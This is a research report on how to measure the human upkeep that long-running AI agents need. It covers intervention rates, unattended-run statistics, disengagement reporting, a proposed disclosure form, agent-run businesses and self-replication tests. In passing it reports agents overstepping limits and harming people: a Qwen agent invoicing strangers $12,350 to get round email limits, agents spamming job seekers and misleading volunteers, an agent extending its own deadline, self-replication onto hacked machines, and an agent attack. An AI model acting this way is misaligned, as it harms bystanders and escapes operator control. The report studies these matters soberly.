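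Suppose the imaginary bookshop agent runs day and night for 28 days, or 672 hours. Its operator restarts it three times, sends four steering messages, cancels one bad order and rewrites the prompt once. These tasks take her 140 minutes in total. She also approves 42 purchases at two minutes each, and a student shelves books for an hour a day on 20 weekdays.

| Measure | Calculation | Without approvals and shelving | With them |
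|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions per hour | Interventions divided by hours of running | One every 75 hours | One every 9.5 hours |
| Human minutes per agent-hour | Minutes people spent divided by hours of running, added up over all agents | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| Longest unattended run | Longest gap between two interventions | 9 days | A weekend |
| Share of necessary interventions | Interventions without which the run would have failed, divided by all interventions | Unknown | Unknown |

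An operator who leaves out approvals and physical labour should say so.

Counting interventions per hour gives a one-word message the same weight as a day spent rebuilding the scaffold. *Deep Researcher Agent* (2026) describes a system that ran machine-learning experiments for more than 30 days and received a human directive about once every three to five days, mostly to change direction. That rate covers only directives, so it would leave out any other upkeep, such as daily server restarts.

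In robotics, *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) accounts for length by defining the intervention rate as the share of time steps in which an intervention is under way, averaged over all runs. It pairs this with the success rate. The pairing matters because an operator can reduce the intervention rate to zero by letting the agent fail.

Another option is to separate one-time fixes from recurring help. *MatHarness* (2026), which presents an agent for materials science, does this and argues that only the recurring help measures continuous autonomy. That seems fair for a laboratory that runs the same kind of study many times. It overstates autonomy in a one-off deployment, because an agent that has a new one-time problem every week still needs human help every week.

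Human minutes measure the size of each intervention, and they can differ a lot between agents that look equally good. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review at a rate of 39.2% and the other at 29.6%. Fewer interventions also don't necessarily mean less work. A researcher at METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, warned that an agent needing half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, each of which takes more labour to fix (METR, 2026).

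Time spent watching is harder to count. An operator who watches the agent's log all afternoon without intervening has still spent the afternoon on it, and she might have stepped in. It is best to record this time separately. Watching may not help much. In a study of 36 people overseeing a programming agent, also cited in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the participants were confident but missed defects with no outward sign.

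The longest unattended run is easy to understand, but it tends to increase with the number of runs. If an agent needs help at random about once every 10 hours, the longest of 100 gaps between interventions will average about 52 hours. An operator who publishes only the longest gap makes the agent seem to run about five times as long without help as it does on average.

An unattended run may also depend on software that people wrote to do the upkeep. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents carried out five research projects, each taking 6.5 to 11.7 active hours to reach a first draft. The human set an API key, opened the terminal and did nothing else during the runs. A separate management agent sent messages that got the research agents working again 14 times, 12 of them after they had hit usage limits. Without the management agent, a person would have had to send those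 messages.

The fourth measure is the one most people want to know and the hardest to get, because it depends on what would have happened without the intervention. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 1,403 errors that agents made while browsing or editing documents, and found that the agents recovered from 725 (52%) on their own. Stepping in at every error would therefore have been unnecessary about half the time. People seem to step in too often. In *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026), they intervened on 37% of the brain teasers that a student would have solved alone, and on 40% when they had full information, though there were only six such questions.

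Asking people afterwards which interventions were necessary won't produce a reliable count. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), annotators reviewed one agent's 56 actions and marked where it had needed help. Their counts ranged from 6 to 15. One run is a tiny sample, but an operator judging her own interventions would probably be no more consistent.

### What the AI Village's figures come to

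The rate of human messages depends on whether the kickoff message is counted and whether time is measured in hours or agent-hours. Binksmith's June 2026 estimate for the AI Village was one kickoff message and one to four steering messages in a 20-hour week. Fifteen agents running for 20 hours make 300 agent-hours, so counting every message gives one every 4 to 10 hours, or every 60 to 150 agent-hours. Leaving out the kickoff message gives one every 5 to 20 hours, or every 75 to 300 agent-hours.

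Dividing by agent-hours is right for repairs to one agent's computer but misleading for messages that everyone in the chat reads. If AI Digest doubled the number of agents and its staff sent the same messages as before, the number of messages per agent-hour would halve even though no agent had become more independent.

None of these rates includes account set-up, approvals or silent repairs, and approvals alone could take more staff time than messages. At five minutes a message, staff would spend 10 to 25 minutes a week on messages, or 2 to 5 seconds per agent-hour. If each agent also asked for permission to contact someone twice a week, and staff took three minutes over each request, approvals would add 90 minutes a week, or 18 seconds per agent-hour. The minutes per message, the minutes per request and the number of requests are invented.

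Twenty hours is also only about 12% of a week, and the rates don't show how the agents would have coped with the other 148 hours.

### Why a good week says little about six months

An agent that usually gets through a short run without human help can have almost no chance of getting through a long one. Suppose failures that need a person occur at random, once every four weeks on average. The chance of a week without one is about 78% (e^−0.25). Over 26 weeks, the expected number of failures is 6.5, and the chance of having none is about 0.15% (e^−6.5). A successful one-week demonstration is therefore very weak evidence of how the agent would do over half a year.

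A run without failures also puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If failures occur at a constant rate *r*, the chance of none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*). This drops to 5% when *rT* is about 3, so after *T* hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*T*. After a week (168 hours) without a failure, an agent might still need help as often as every 56 hours. MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a volunteer programmer, was continuously active for 59 hours. Even if nobody helped it during that time, it might have needed help as often as every 20 hours or so.

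Demonstrating high reliability takes many runs. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent has at least a 95% chance of lasting 26 weeks would take 59 runs of 26 weeks with no failures. A similar problem arises with short tasks. A METR researcher estimated that measuring performance at 99% reliability would take about 300 highly varied tasks of each length. This is consistent with the rule that, if n runs produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence (3/300 = 1%).

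### When the failure rate changes

The upper bound of 3/*T* assumes that an agent is as likely to fail in its hundredth hour as in its first. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed a similar constant risk within individual tasks. If each further minute of a task carries the same risk of failure, an agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long. Ord measured task length by how long a person would need, so this half-life does not measure how long the agent runs.

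He changed his mind in 2026, after later analyses found that the failure rate seemed to fall as a task went on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that this conclusion doesn't follow either, because the tasks differ in difficulty. The same problem would affect a comparison of deployments. If half of 100 agents have a 1% chance of failing each day and the other half have a 20% chance, 10.5% should fail on the first day. By the 21st day nearly all the fragile agents have gone, and only about 1.3% of the remainder fail, even though no agent has become more reliable. Running the same agent on the same task many times can show whether its own failure rate falls over time.

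The rate could well rise over a long deployment. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* distinguishes repeated exposure, where a longer run has more chances to go wrong, from contamination, where an agent keeps mistaken information and uses it again. Repeated exposure is compatible with a constant rate, but contamination raises the rate because an agent whose notes accumulate errors has more ways to fail each week. Gemini 2.5 Pro's growing conviction that an adversary controlled its computer looks like a case of contamination.

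Some failures come on a fixed date. If the bookshop's login expires after 90 days and only the operator can renew it, every 30-day run will pass and every 26-week run will fail. Ten 30-day runs without a failure add up to 300 days, so the rule gives an upper bound of one failure every 100 days, but the agent would still stop on day 90. Experimenters therefore can't replace one long run with many short ones unless they know that nothing builds up or expires.

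A single fault can stop fifteen agents that share a server, so 300 agent-hours in the Village are weaker evidence than 300 agent-hours from separate machines.

### California's disengagement reports

California has already tried to judge machines by how often people step in. From 2014, its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report every "disengagement", in which a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or another concern. The last of these annual reports covered more than nine million test miles, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles...* (2026).

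Journalists and campaigners divided the miles by the disengagements. Claims Journal (2020) gave 13,219 miles per disengagement for Waymo in 2019 and 12,221 for Cruise. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog pointed out that Nuro's figure had fallen from 2,044 miles in 2024 to 646 in 2025. However, the California DMV warned that the reports were not designed for comparing companies.

Self-driving car companies could change their disengagement numbers by changing what they counted or where they drove. 4brad's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* reports that Apple counted every kind of disengagement for half a year, including ordinary software warnings, then counted only significant ones and got much better numbers. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies self-driving cars, called comparisons between companies "worse than meaningless" in Stanford CIS's *Everyone hates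 California's self-driving car reports*. He said that if he wanted to look good, he would do a lot of easy freeway miles in California and his real testing elsewhere.

The safety drivers' caution also affected the figures. According to 4brad's *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more*, their employers told them to take over if they had any concern, and often nothing was wrong. Cruise's co-founder Kyle Vogt said in Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken* that some takeovers were a courtesy to other drivers. Smith's criticism deserves more weight than Vogt's because companies had an interest in discrediting a number that might embarrass them, but the two agree on the main point.

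New rules adopted on 28 April 2026 ended the disengagement reports. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because they had included precautionary and routine interventions. The legal definition of a disengagement, as quoted in the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), was narrower and covered detected failures and cases in which safety required the driver to take control. Since the state's own documents describe the term differently, companies are unlikely to have counted disengagements the same way.

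The new rules focus more on what the car did. Companies testing cars must report takeovers that follow a system failure and hard braking on faster roads, which the rules define by exact thresholds for speed and deceleration. They must also report immobilisations, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and can't continue unless a person drives it, on the spot or remotely. For each immobilisation, they state how many minutes the car was stopped, what people tried before taking the controls, and whether several of the company's cars stopped at the same time.

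Most of this carries over to agents. For example, the number of hours an agent was stuck before anyone helped would be more informative than the number of times someone helped, because it depends less on how nervous the operator is. An operator could still get a good result by giving the agent easy work, just as a car company could by driving on empty freeways.

### Anthropic's study of agent autonomy

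Anthropic's February 2026 study measured the time between human inputs in Claude Code. A turn begins when Claude starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat as the number of users doubled.

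Anthropic notes that the increase was smooth across model releases and infers that models can handle more autonomy than users give them. This is plausible, but Anthropic didn't test it by leaving agents alone for longer. The longest turns also share some of the weakness of the longest unattended run, because they come from the most patient users with the biggest tasks. A faster model would shorten these turns even if it needed no more help.

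Anthropic's own staff stepped in less over time. Between August and December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But sessions vary in length, so this isn't a rate per hour. (OpenAI's figure for research tasks with at least one intervention has the same limitation.)

The study's most useful finding for counting upkeep is that, as people gain experience, they tend to replace approving each step with interrupting when needed. New users let Claude act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Whether people seem to become more or less involved therefore depends on whether one counts interruptions or approvals.

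Anthropic could see only single actions by agents that other companies build on its models. It had no reliable way to link these actions into sessions, so the study doesn't measure how long any always-on agent in this group ran. Claude judged that 73% of the actions had a human in the loop in some way, but this figure is probably too high because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. A later Anthropic report covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, but these were also interactive.

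### What METR's time horizon measures

METR's time horizon measures how difficult a task an agent can do, though people sometimes mistake it for how long the agent can work alone. METR has skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they need. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5 this was about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The agent usually works several times faster than a person, so it could finish a five-hour task within an hour or two.

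An agent can also keep running for a long time while doing only short tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row wouldn't count as a thousand-hour task, because they could be split among many people. Much of shopkeeping is also made up of short tasks, such as answering a customer, reordering drinks and changing a price. But the agent still has to be running at the end of the month and remember what it ordered at the beginning.

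METR's tests also involve upkeep that the score leaves out. An evaluation consists of about 1,000 runs, which in theory take a day, but METR often has to restart them because its infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. Leaving these restarts out of the score is reasonable when the aim is to find out whether a model can do the task, since a broken server isn't the model's fault. In a shop run by an agent, though, the same broken server would end the unattended run.

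A longer horizon may well help an agent keep running, because an agent that programs better is more likely to be able to repair its own scaffold. But the relationship could be weak, because METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a screen and clicking, and misplaced clicks caused most of Gemini's troubles in the Village.

### A disclosure form

A survey of AI research systems, *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), found that 21 of the 24 it could assess disclosed at least one point where a human could step in. This doesn't tell readers how often anyone did. An experimenter could report this by filling in a form like the one below, which is a proposal and not an existing standard.

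| Item | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Agent | Model and scaffold, with the date of every change to either |
| Running time | Start and end, hours switched on, hours actually working, number of agents |
| Provisioning | Accounts, money, computers and identity checks that people supplied, and anything they had to renew |
| Automatic help | Timers, restart scripts, and other agents whose job is to restart or correct this one |
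| Each intervention | Time, kind, who acted, minutes spent, how long the agent had been stuck, what it had tried, and whether it asked for help |
| Approvals | Requests, refusals, changes people made before approving, and typical waiting time |
| Physical labour | Hours, and who decided what needed doing |
| Watching | Hours people spent monitoring without acting |
| Problems left alone | Faults people noticed and chose not to fix |
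| Longest unattended run | Length, and what ended it |
| Evidence | For each answer, whether it comes from a log, a person's memory or an estimate |

The form has a row for problems left alone to cover cases like Mona's empty display case in Stockholm. For a small project, completing the form might take an hour or two if someone kept notes, but might be nearly impossible otherwise.

### A hands-off test

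The form describes a deployment as it happened. To find out how long an agent lasts alone, somebody has to leave it alone on purpose. A test could work like this:

1. Fix the model, prompt, tools and memory system before the start. If anyone changes them, the run ends and a new one begins.
2. Supply all the accounts and money in advance, and publish the list. Shop workers may carry boxes, but only on the agent's instructions.
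3. Write down what will end a run, such as 26 weeks on the clock, 48 hours without any useful action, or a risk of harm to someone. Otherwise the staff may be tempted to stop after a good month.
4. Have software log every human action with its date and time, including logins to the server. Keep the log where the agent can't edit it.
5. Don't answer requests for help, but record them.
6. Repeat the run several times from the same starting point, with separate accounts and machines.

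A separate log is a sensible precaution even when the agent is honest. In three of the five runs in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, the agent mistook an old message for a new one after its scaffold had summarised its history, and extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds. The researchers relied on the management agent's records rather than the agent's own.

Runs that people stop for safety are neither successes nor failures, so they need to be counted carefully. Survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last, has a standard method for handling such runs. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies it to agents that had not ended their task when an experiment finished after 20 steps.

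Suppose an experimenter starts five runs. One fails in week 4, the staff stop one in week 6 because the agent is about to send threatening emails, one fails in week 9, and two reach week 26. Four of the five survive week 4, and two of the three still running survive week 9, so the estimated chance of lasting 26 weeks is 4/5 × 2/3, or about 53%. Counting the stopped run as a failure would give 40%, and counting it as a success would give 60%. The method assumes that the stopped agent would have lasted about as long as the others, which may be too optimistic given the threatening emails.

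To estimate how many interventions are necessary, the experimenter could run a second set of copies with the usual help and compare how many finish in each set. Both sets would have to be fairly large. If all five copies in a set lasted 26 weeks, that would show, with 95% confidence, only that the agent has at least a 55% chance of lasting that long under those conditions. Ten out of ten would raise that minimum to 74%.

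## Does upkeep show that the agents could not have run alone?

Upkeep usually doesn't show that the agents could not have run alone, because in most of the documented cases people helped before anyone could find out what the agent would have done without them. A few projects that tried to do without an operator in 2026 give better evidence. So far, that evidence favours the view that agents can't run alone, because no agent in these projects seems to have covered its own running costs for long.

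### The sceptical argument

People paid for the servers and the models, passed identity checks, signed leases, restarted frozen machines and reminded agents of things they had forgotten. If people had neglected any of these tasks for long enough, the agent would have stopped or gone badly off course, however well it did the rest of its job. A sceptic can therefore argue that the deployments are evidence about people and software working together, and that the software alone can't be credited with keeping them running.

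A low number of interventions doesn't weaken this argument much, because a rare intervention can still be essential. For example, Rogue Agents is a small business that consists of several AI agents and one human founder. In its *What does it actually cost to run AI agents* (2026), one of the agents writes that the business used up its web-hosting credits on 20 October. The agents couldn't update the site until the next day, when the founder upgraded to a paid plan listed at $9 a month. Otherwise the business would have had to move to another free host or leave the site unchanged for a few weeks.

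The argument goes too far if it treats every kind of dependence as a failing. A shopkeeper relies on a landlord, a bank and a plumber, but she still runs the shop. However, she pays them from the shop's earnings and can replace them if they let her down, while most of the agents got free help from an operator they couldn't replace. So it matters a great deal whether an agent could get the same help without its operator, either from other agents or by earning money to pay people.

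### The reply

An intervention doesn't show whether the agent would have failed or recovered without it. In *When to Intervene?*, agents recovered from about half of their errors on their own, so many of the interventions in longer deployments may also have been unnecessary. A rescued run therefore proves neither a company's claim that its agent is autonomous nor the reassuring view that agents can't survive without people.

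Operators also chose many of the limits for safety, including the rule that stopped Claudius from paying for things itself.

Bottleneck Labs, which tests agents on real businesses, lifted most such limits in the summer of 2026. Its *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test that gave seven agents 72 hours to make as much money as they could. Each agent had an unlocked computer, an email address, a way to take card payments and $300 in a bank account. Together they sent 2,797 emails, attracted 11 genuine visitors and earned nothing apart from $5 that one agent paid itself.

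Three days is a short time to start a business, and many human founders would have earned nothing either. The agents' behaviour is more informative than their revenue. An agent running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 reached its email limits and started sending invoices instead, because the payment company would deliver those itself. It billed strangers $12,350 for work they hadn't asked for. When complaints came in, people at Bottleneck Labs stopped the run and cancelled the invoices. They also stopped an agent running on Grok 4.5, which had spammed people looking for jobs.

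Some of the limits exist because of what agents do without them, so an operator who removes an approval gate may have to spend more time watching the agent. An unattended run can also be weak evidence that an agent can work alone. In the experiment, almost every agent chose to sleep for most of its time, one for more than 40 hours in a row, and a sleeping agent is unlikely to need human help.

The last part of the reply is that newer models need less help. Tekofsky reports that the AI Village's agents "needed less and less assistance over time". By the end of 2025, GPT-5.2 had not shown o3's habit of dropping its assigned goal to work on spreadsheets, and Gemini 3 Pro kept working despite the kind of setbacks that had made Gemini 2.5 Pro despair.

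Agents also did well without help in a long game in October 2026. According to РБК-Украина's *Четыре бота и 27 часов*, a Ukrainian news report, Google put four agents running on Gemini 4 Argon into a new Minecraft world, and they beat the final boss, a dragon, in 27 hours and 14 minutes without human intervention. They died 605 times, but Minecraft brings dead players back automatically, so the game provided unlimited restarts. The agents also had no bills to pay or accounts to renew.

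This part of the reply is right about steering and rescue, which people do because an agent has made a mistake or gone off task. It's much weaker for provisioning and physical labour. GPT-5.2 may stay on task better than o3 did, but a person still had to set up its Google account.

### Sorting the interventions

Whether a particular intervention supports the sceptic depends on why the person stepped in.

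| Why people stepped in | Example | What it shows about the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent had failed and was not recovering | Gemini 2.5 Pro misclicked for about two weeks before people explained its mistake | It probably needed the help |
| The agent was not permitted to act | People completed Claudius's purchases | Little, since it never got to try |
| A person wanted to save time or protect others | Village staff stopped agents from misleading volunteers about payment and ethics approval | The agents would probably have kept going, and misled people |
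| Nobody tested whether the agent needed help | People restocked Claudius's fridge | It's unclear whether Claudius could have found someone else to do it |

Some interventions fit more than one category. For example, nobody tested whether Claudius could pay for its purchases, but a rule prevented it from trying, so they count as not permitted. The untested category is for cases in which people helped as a matter of course.

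These untested cases are probably the most common. They include nearly all the physical labour, most of the account set-up and server bills, and any restart that an engineer did at the first sign of trouble. Attendants at Andon Market work throughout opening hours, while the accounts of Project Vend and the AI Village describe only a few episodes like Gemini's two weeks of misclicks. Ayrey's approval of Truth Terminal's posts is also untested, because he never published a comparison with what the model would have posted without him.

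The main uncertainty is how many approval requests the Village's agents made, which is unknown. If there were thousands, cases where the agents lacked permission could outnumber the untested ones. Clear failures are unlikely to be the largest group however the cases are counted. Published accounts probably include a larger share of them than of routine restarts, because they make the best stories.

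Restrictions also differ in who can lift them. Anthropic could have given Claudius a payment card at any time, but legal restrictions are harder to lift. An AI agent called Tally has 60 days to make a business called Running Unattended profitable. The business's *A business with nobody at the desk* explains that a human set up the accounts because this involved "bank-side things an AI legally can't do". Even a much better model could not legally do this without a person.

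The clear failures are the best evidence that the agents could not have run alone, but most of them had narrow causes, such as misplaced clicks and forgotten facts, that better models or scaffolds may fix. Only a test without human help could settle the untested cases.

### Can agents repair each other?

One agent can't do all of its own repairs. Something else has to notice when its session dies because, in the words of Tally's log, "a dead session can't say it's dead". A second agent could do this.

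In theory, agents that can repair each other would last much longer without human upkeep. An agent with a 2% chance each day of getting stuck for good, as in the earlier example, has about a 16% chance of lasting 90 days alone. If a second agent has the same weakness, and either can repair the other by the next day, the pair fails only if both get stuck on the same day. If their failures are independent, the chance of that is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04% a day, so the pair has about a 96% chance of lasting 90 days (0.9996^90).

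But two agents that share a server, a bank account or a model will often fail together. In Project Vend, for instance, Seymour Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots. If half of each agent's failures come from a cause that stops both agents, the pair has a 1% chance each day of a shared failure, and its chance of lasting 90 days falls to about 40%.

The Village gives mixed evidence. In summer 2025 its agents sent each other "therapy nudges", messages meant to get another agent out of a loop or make it check whether a bug was real. In June 2026 they took only minutes to talk Gemini out of its theory about an adversary, though staff had organised the intervention. But Tekofsky also found that agents spread errors to each other. Gemini 2.5 Pro's complaints about broken software led others to doubt their own computers. In a few experiments, staff gave one of the Village's goals to an agent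 working alone, and it was typically about as effective as the whole group.

The Minecraft agents were better at helping each other. PlayGround.ru's *Команда из четырех ИИ-агентов Gemini 4 Argon полностью прошла Minecraft* describes an agent that drowned while carrying all 12 items needed to reach the dragon. It had sent its location to another agent, which picked up the items two and a half minutes before they would have disappeared. Later, the dragon's software got stuck. All four agents jumped to their deaths within six minutes so that the game would unload that part of the world and restart the dragon.

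The four agents made a real repair without being told how, and engineers often have to restart a machine to fix this kind of fault. However, the agents made the repair inside a game that was still running. If the computer hosting the game had crashed, all four would have stopped at once. A fifth agent watched the game and confirmed that no human had helped, but it could only report on what happened inside the game.

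Neither example shows that agents can replace the operator for long. The Minecraft run lasted just over a day. The Village's agents have worked together since April 2025, but people have maintained their computers and accounts throughout.

### Can agents hire people?

An agent with money could pay people to do its upkeep. Luna already hired people for Andon Market, though with Andon Labs' money.

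RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets agents hire people directly. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 tasks listed publicly on 20 February. Of these, 99 (32.7%) came through channels meant for software and the rest through the ordinary website. This split doesn't show how many tasks came from agents, because a person can use the software channels and a bot can use the website. The site's labels don't help either, since they describe 300 of the 303 posters as human.

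The tasks attracted nearly 51,000 applications, but task posters had filled only about 295 of the 12,049 places, or 2.4%. (The paper once gives 295 as the number of tasks, which doesn't fit its other figures.) Of the 37 tasks marked as completed, 35 had no worker recorded.

The German newspaper *Die Zeit* was more sceptical, according to *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026), a blog post by Artificial Studio, a company that sells AI tools. Christopher Helm, a researcher who had discovered that the site's data was unprotected, found no bookings on any worker's profile. This is hard to reconcile with 295 filled places, unless workers got a place without the site recording a booking.

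*Die Zeit* also looked into Memeothy, a bot with a reputation for hiring people. Three people who had said it hired them admitted that they had contacted it first and dealt with it on X rather than on RentAHuman. The bot took more than a week to answer the newspaper, which suggests that a person was writing its replies.

WIRED reporter Reece Rogers spent two days trying to get work on the site. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that no agent approached him, even at $5 an hour. He then applied for tasks himself, and an agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials to Anthropic for a start-up. When he hesitated, Adi sent him ten messages in 24 hours.

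The site was still running in July 2026. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) cites the platform's count of more than 776,000 sign-ups and notes that an agent hiring there usually works for a company or a developer. A person who takes such a job indirectly works for the agent's operator, much as the attendants at Andon Market do.

Few of the listed tasks had much to do with keeping an agent running. The closest were around ten requests for workers' accounts, credentials or the use of their identity, which an operator normally supplies. Mehta and Deshkumar class these as fraud or impersonation. An agent that tried to replace its operator this way might find a willing worker, but the accounts could easily be suspended.

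There seems to be no good first-hand evidence that an agent has used the site to keep itself running. The site has enough workers but too few agents with money and a reason to hire them. Luna shows that an agent can recruit and manage people once someone else has provided the money.

### Agents that have to earn their keep

Some projects in 2026 required agents to cover their own costs. The most ambitious was Automaton, which the developer Sigil Wen announced on 17 February. Pplware's Portuguese article *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas* explains the rules. Each automaton starts with a cryptocurrency wallet and must use it to pay for its servers and computing. It can earn more by building products or selling services, can use any profit to fund a copy of itself, and stops running when its wallet is empty.

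Conway Research's project page defines an automaton as an agent with "No human operator required". The same page has an update from Wen saying that he had bought more servers for the automatons, and a promise that the developers will fix things that break. So Wen was still provisioning servers and doing repairs, but for all the automatons at once.

ChainCatcher reports that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, denied that such agents were truly autonomous, because their models still came from companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. That standard is too strict. A shop that buys electricity from a power company is still independent in the ordinary sense, and an agent that paid for its model and could switch to another company would be in much the same position. In a post that ForkLog quotes, Buterin also objected to the aim itself, writing that "lengthening the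 feedback distance between humans and AIs" was not good for the world.

It's unclear whether any automaton has supported itself for long. TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview with Wen, claims that two days after the announcement, thousands of agents were running autonomously and using up $1,000 in server credits within minutes. Nobody seems to have confirmed this, and the claim doesn't cover what the agents earned.

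Bottleneck Labs' figures show how hard it would be for the agents to break even. It spent about $2,800 running the seven models, or $400 per agent, but each agent had only $300. If the agents had paid for their own models, the average one would have run out of money before the 72 hours ended, even though most were asleep much of the time.

Giving an agent an existing business didn't solve the problem. In *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an earlier test by Bottleneck Labs, an agent took over an iPhone app for 24 hours. The app went from 61 users to 66 and made no new revenue. Bottleneck Labs puts the loss at $447, but the agent's balance fell by only $99.50, so most of the loss was presumably the cost of running the model.

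Other agents did no better. By the second evening, Tally had not sold any copies of its $39 guide to running an agent. Two days is far too short a time to judge it, but Tally had also found another AI-run business that sold similar products and still reported no revenue after about 200 days, which is more discouraging.

A developer who calls himself Vechen claims to have seen an agent earn money. According to OhmyNews' Korean article *'사용자 사망' 알리자, AI가 가장 먼저 한 행동... 섬뜩했다*, he told several agents in November 2026 that their owner had died and that they didn't need anyone's permission. An agent running on Google's Gemini 4 Neon opened a cryptocurrency wallet, sent about 40 sub-agents to enter online contests, and won about $5 in 30 hours. Soha's Vietnamese report *Chủ nhân giả vờ qua đời, Gemini AI tự mở ví tiền* adds that the agent fixed a bug in its own scaffold and ended up with about $5.52.

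Nobody seems to have checked these claims independently. If they are true, the repair may be more impressive than the money, since people usually fix scaffolds. Five dollars in 30 hours is about 17 cents an hour, while Bottleneck Labs' agents cost about $5.60 an hour each to run. The two set-ups were very different, so the comparison is rough, but Neon would probably have needed to earn many times more to pay for itself. It was also using an AI subscription that had not yet expired. Soha reports that some of its backup services stopped when there was a billing problem with Google Cloud.

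### Tests of self-replication

An agent that could copy itself to a new machine whenever the old one failed would not need a person to restart it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models on some of the skills an agent would need to copy itself this way, such as buying time on a server or passing the identity checks of a financial service.

In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 such evaluations, and two models had exceeded 60% by the summer of 2025. The models were best at getting money and computing power. They had more trouble getting a copy running on a new machine and keeping their access to it. These weaknesses matter most for upkeep, because an agent that runs for months has to keep its server long after buying it.

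AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* repeated this warning in December 2025. The tests check each skill separately, and some use simulated payment companies and cloud providers. AISI says a model probably has to be able to do all the tasks to replicate by itself, but even then it might not manage the whole process.

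An agent that has to complete five steps in a row, with an independent 60% chance at each, will complete all five about 8% of the time (0.6^5). If it can safely try each step twice, its chance at each rises to 84%, and its overall chance to about 42%. Its overall chance therefore depends heavily on whether a failed attempt loses its money or gets its account suspended.

Later models have done much better on a different test. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the non-profit Palisade Research found that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of self-replication attempts, compared with about 5% for Claude Opus 4 a year earlier. Claude can't copy itself, because Anthropic keeps the model on its own servers, so the agents launched copies of Qwen, a freely available model. The researchers had also told the agents to replicate, so the test doesn't show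 whether they would try it unasked.

Palisade's targets were easier to hack than most real systems. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* notes that they were intentionally vulnerable. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compares such test environments to "soft jelly" and says the results might look far less scary on a company network with even a medium level of monitoring. The result is stronger evidence that agents can copy themselves than that the copies would last, because a copy on someone else's machine survives only until the machine's owner notices and removes it.

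In several incidents in 2026, laboratories' agents acted outside their instructions. AISI examined one of these, an attack by Anthropic's Mythos 5, in October. The agents were using infrastructure that people maintained, so the incidents do not show that agents could maintain it themselves.
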